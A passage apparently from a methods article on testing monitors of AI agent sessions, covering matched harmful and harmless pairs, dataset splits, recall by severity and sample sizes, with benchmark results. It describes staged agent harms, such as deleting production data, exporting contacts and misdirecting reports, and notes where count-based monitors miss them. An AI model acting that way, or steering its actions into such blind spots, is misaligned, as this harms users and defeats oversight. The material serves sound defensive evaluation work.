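| What changes | Harmful version | Harmless control | Effect on the count vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| One argument | A report goes to a stranger | It goes to a new client | None in either version |
| The order of two calls | The agent deletes a folder before the backup | It reads two unrelated files in reverse order | None in either version |
| One new tool | The agent exports the address book with a new tool | It checks spelling with a new tool | The same in both if new tools share a coordinate |

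The controls matter most in the last row, because a detector that flags every new tool would rank all the harmful versions above the original sessions and appear perfect. But it would tie on every comparison with the spelling tool.

Pairs for the first row can be built in large numbers. *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,970 episodes with matched safe controls. In each episode, a malicious tool behaves normally while the agent tries it out, then does harm only if the final call has certain arguments. In one pair, both final calls go to `web_search`, but the harmful one turns off cross-checking and citations.

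Two people checked 1,753 candidate pairs, partly to make sure that the change was minimal and didn't reveal the label. They agreed to keep 1,496 and reject 164, and disagreed about 93. An operator who generates pairs automatically should expect to repair or discard a fair number.

Editing a finished log also leaves out side effects, such as queries that fail after a deletion. The operator should make a second version of each pair by rerunning the agent in a sandbox from the changed step. If counts score 0.5 on the edited logs and 0.7 on the reruns, the improvement comes from side effects.

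### Step three: separate tasks, tools and periods

The detectors now need training, and the split between training and test data has to prevent them from recognising familiar sessions. Both members of a pair belong in the same set, as do all variants of a task. The AUROC of Zavrak's metadata detector fell by 0.26 when no task appeared in both sets.

New tasks, new tools and later periods should be separate tests, because a detector may cope with one and fail on another. For each test, the operator should report the *tool coverage*, which Abbasi and colleagues define as

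$$\kappa=\frac{\text{test calls to tools that occur in training}}{\text{all tool calls in the test set}}$$

Coverage can be very low. When Abbasi and colleagues moved from AgentDrift to AgentDojo, only 7 of the 67 tools were familiar, and about 70% of the traces contained none of those 7. Xiao and colleagues recommend that tests on later periods include at least one neighbouring period.

Yu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *CAShift*, tested several kinds of change separately on cloud systems. They trained detectors on system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system, from one version of the website software WordPress. Then they changed the application, its version, or the container runtime, which is the software that starts and isolates applications. DeepLog's results were:

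| Test data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same set-up as in training | 0.963 | 0.934 | 0.948 |
| WordPress 5.6 | 0.834 | 0.910 | 0.871 |
| WordPress 4.8 | 0.592 | 0.924 | 0.721 |
| Another application, Joomla | 0.607 | 0.904 | 0.727 |
| Another runtime, cri-o | 0.522 | 0.948 | 0.673 |

DeepLog still found over 90% of the attacks each time, but it raised many more false alarms. About half of the test traces seem to be attacks, since a detector that flagged nearly every trace had a precision of 0.50. Flagging every trace would then give an F1 of 0.67, so DeepLog was almost useless after the runtime changed.

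For an agent, similar changes would be a new kind of task, a new version of the language model, or a different set of tools. The operator should also test the detector after retraining, because retraining can make it worse. In one of the CAShift experiments, retraining a neural network on a tenth of the new logs reduced its F1 from 0.934 to 0.573. Retraining it the same way on half of the new logs raised its F1 to 0.987.

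### Step four: recall by kind and severity

A single score can hide the failures that matter most. In this invented example, the detector finds 76% of the harmful sessions:

| Kind of event | Severity | Cases | Found within the review budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless repeated calls | Low | 300 | 285 (95%) |
| Message to the wrong recipient | Medium | 70 | 14 (20%) |
| Deletion of production data | High | 30 | 3 (10%) |

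The overall figure mostly reflects how many cases of each kind the operator happened to collect. The last row better indicates whether the detector would detect serious losses. Someone should assign severity levels before the detector runs, for example by whether the damage is reversible and how much it would cost.

CAShift allows a similar contrast because most of its 20 attacks have a standard severity score from 0 to 10. LogAnomaly, a detector that uses the order and counts of templates, averaged an F1 of 0.954. Its lowest F1, 0.816, was on an attack with a severity of 8.6 that lets an intruder break out of a container. Its F1 was 0.935 on a flaw with a severity of 3.0.

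To apply a budget of 100 reviews a day, the company with a million sessions a day can score one ordinary day and note the 100th-highest score. A test case counts as found if it scores higher than that. A tied case gets partial credit equal to its chance of being picked for review. Comparing each case with the ordinary day separately keeps hundreds of staged cases from displacing one another in the top 100.

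Yan and colleagues instead combine the two kinds of error in one score:

$$G=\max(0,\;100-2a-1.5r)$$

where $a$ is the percentage of malicious calls that the detector accepts and $r$ the percentage of harmless calls that it rejects. Their best detector had error rates of 4.2% and 5.0%, which gives a score of about 84. This metric correctly gives zero to a detector that rejects everything. But rejecting 5% of harmless sessions would still swamp the company's reviewers, so a high score doesn't mean that the detector fits the budget.

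### How many harmful cases the test needs

Suppose a detector misses a share $p$ of a certain kind of harmful session. The probability that it misses none of $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. The highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence is the $p$ for which this probability is 5%:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

| Cases, all found | Miss rate could still be |
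|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Even with no misses in 30 cases, the true miss rate could therefore be nearly one in ten. A single miss raises the upper limit to 14.9%, and the operator would need about 470 cases with only one miss to bring it down to 1%.

These numbers apply to each row of the severity table. Testing five kinds of event at three levels of severity, with 300 cases for each combination, would take 4,500 cases, so most operators would have to concentrate on the few kinds they fear most.

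Showing that counts fail takes far fewer cases. If 16 of 20 independent harmful sessions collide, as in the first example, the true collision share is at least about 60% at 95% confidence. An operator can start with a small audit and stop if enough sessions collide.

The formula assumes the cases are independent. If the variants of a task always succeed or fail together, 300 cases made from 30 tasks with ten variants each may provide little more information than 30 independent cases.

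The same limit applies to false alarms. If a detector flags none of 3,000 harmless sessions, its false-positive rate could still be 0.1%, which would mean 1,000 false alarms a day at the company.

### What existing datasets can test

No public dataset covers all four steps, but several could help with one or two of them.

CloudAnoBench is useful because it includes harmless cases that look anomalous. *Towards Generalizable Context-Aware Anomaly Detection* (Zou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark's 1,252 cases, which combine server logs with measurements such as processor load and network traffic. They cover 28 anomalous scenarios, including ransomware and stolen data, and 16 "deceptive" normal ones. For instance, a nightly backup reads a lot from the disk and sends a lot over the network, much as a data thief would, but the log shows that it is a backup.

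An agent benchmark needs harmless sessions like these, since an agent may also have good reason to delete a large folder or export a customer list. However, CloudAnoBench averages only about 28 cases per scenario, so a detector with a perfect score could still have a true miss rate of 10% in any one scenario. The benchmark also can't yet show how well template counts work, because Zou and colleagues gave the older detectors only the measurements, not the logs. One of those detectors, k-means, flagged every normal case.

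CAShift is the best match for the third step, and its severity scores help with the fourth. It contains 27,000 normal traces and either 2,000 or 2,500 attack traces (the paper gives both numbers). The attack traces are replays of 20 attacks, with at least 100 per attack on average, so they are far from independent. The logs also record system calls rather than an agent's tool calls.

TraceSafe is the most useful agent dataset for matched pairs. Each of its unsafe traces is an altered copy of a harmless one. In four of its 12 categories, which contain 360 of the 1,080 unsafe traces, the only change is to a tool's description, so the tool counts stay the same. A collision audit on tool counts that includes the harmless originals would therefore find a collision share of at least a third. That share depends on how many traces TraceSafe includes per category, so it can't be used to estimate how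 often harmful sessions collide in deployment.

Other collections label the kind of harm but have few cases of each. *ATBench* (2026) gives each trace one overall verdict and labels the type of risk in unsafe ones, but doesn't mark the step where the harm occurred. *Agent Safety From Within* counts only 36 ATBench traces with incorrect tool parameters, and 29 traces with tampering or destruction of data in the security part of another benchmark, ASSEBench. A test set containing a fifth of the 36 would have about seven traces, and a monitor that caught all seven could still have a true miss rate of 35%.

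An operator could supplement its own logs of harmless sessions with public ones. The survey by Wang and colleagues lists SWE-chat, a collection of real coding-agent sessions. The other datasets it lists range from actual runs to generated or altered ones.

### Do staged incidents resemble real ones?

An operator with few real incidents has to stage most of the harmful cases, and it is reasonable to doubt that the results carry over to real incidents. Staged data often contain accidental clues, such as the year that appears mostly in AgentDrift's benign runs. A language model wrote CloudAnoBench's logs from descriptions of each scenario because reproducing many of the anomalies on real servers would be unsafe. The normal behaviour may be artificial too. In CAShift, scripts simulated ordinary users by following random links, posting comments and logging in.

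The objection applies less to some parts of the test than to others. Changing only the recipient of an e-mail leaves the count vector the same, whether the session is staged or real. Staged pairs can therefore prove that counts miss this kind of harm, but they can't show what share of real harm is of this kind.

Estimates of recall are more vulnerable because they depend on everything else that happens in a harmful session. Operators can reduce the problem by starting from real sessions, rerunning the agent with its real tools in a sandbox, and staging harmless controls in the same way. Any accidental clue should then appear in both the harmful and the harmless sessions.

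Real incidents are a valuable check, but they are few and not a random sample. If a detector flagged all 19 cases that OpenAI had published by mid-October 2026, its miss rate could still be almost 15%. Harm that leaves obvious traces is also more likely to be noticed, so a test on known incidents will tend to make every detector look better than it is.

Reading a random sample of ordinary sessions avoids this bias, because reviewers then find harmful sessions whether or not anything about them stood out. But this method collects rare cases slowly. If ten sessions in a million are harmful, reviewers who read 1,000 random sessions a day would need more than 80 years to find 300 harmful ones.
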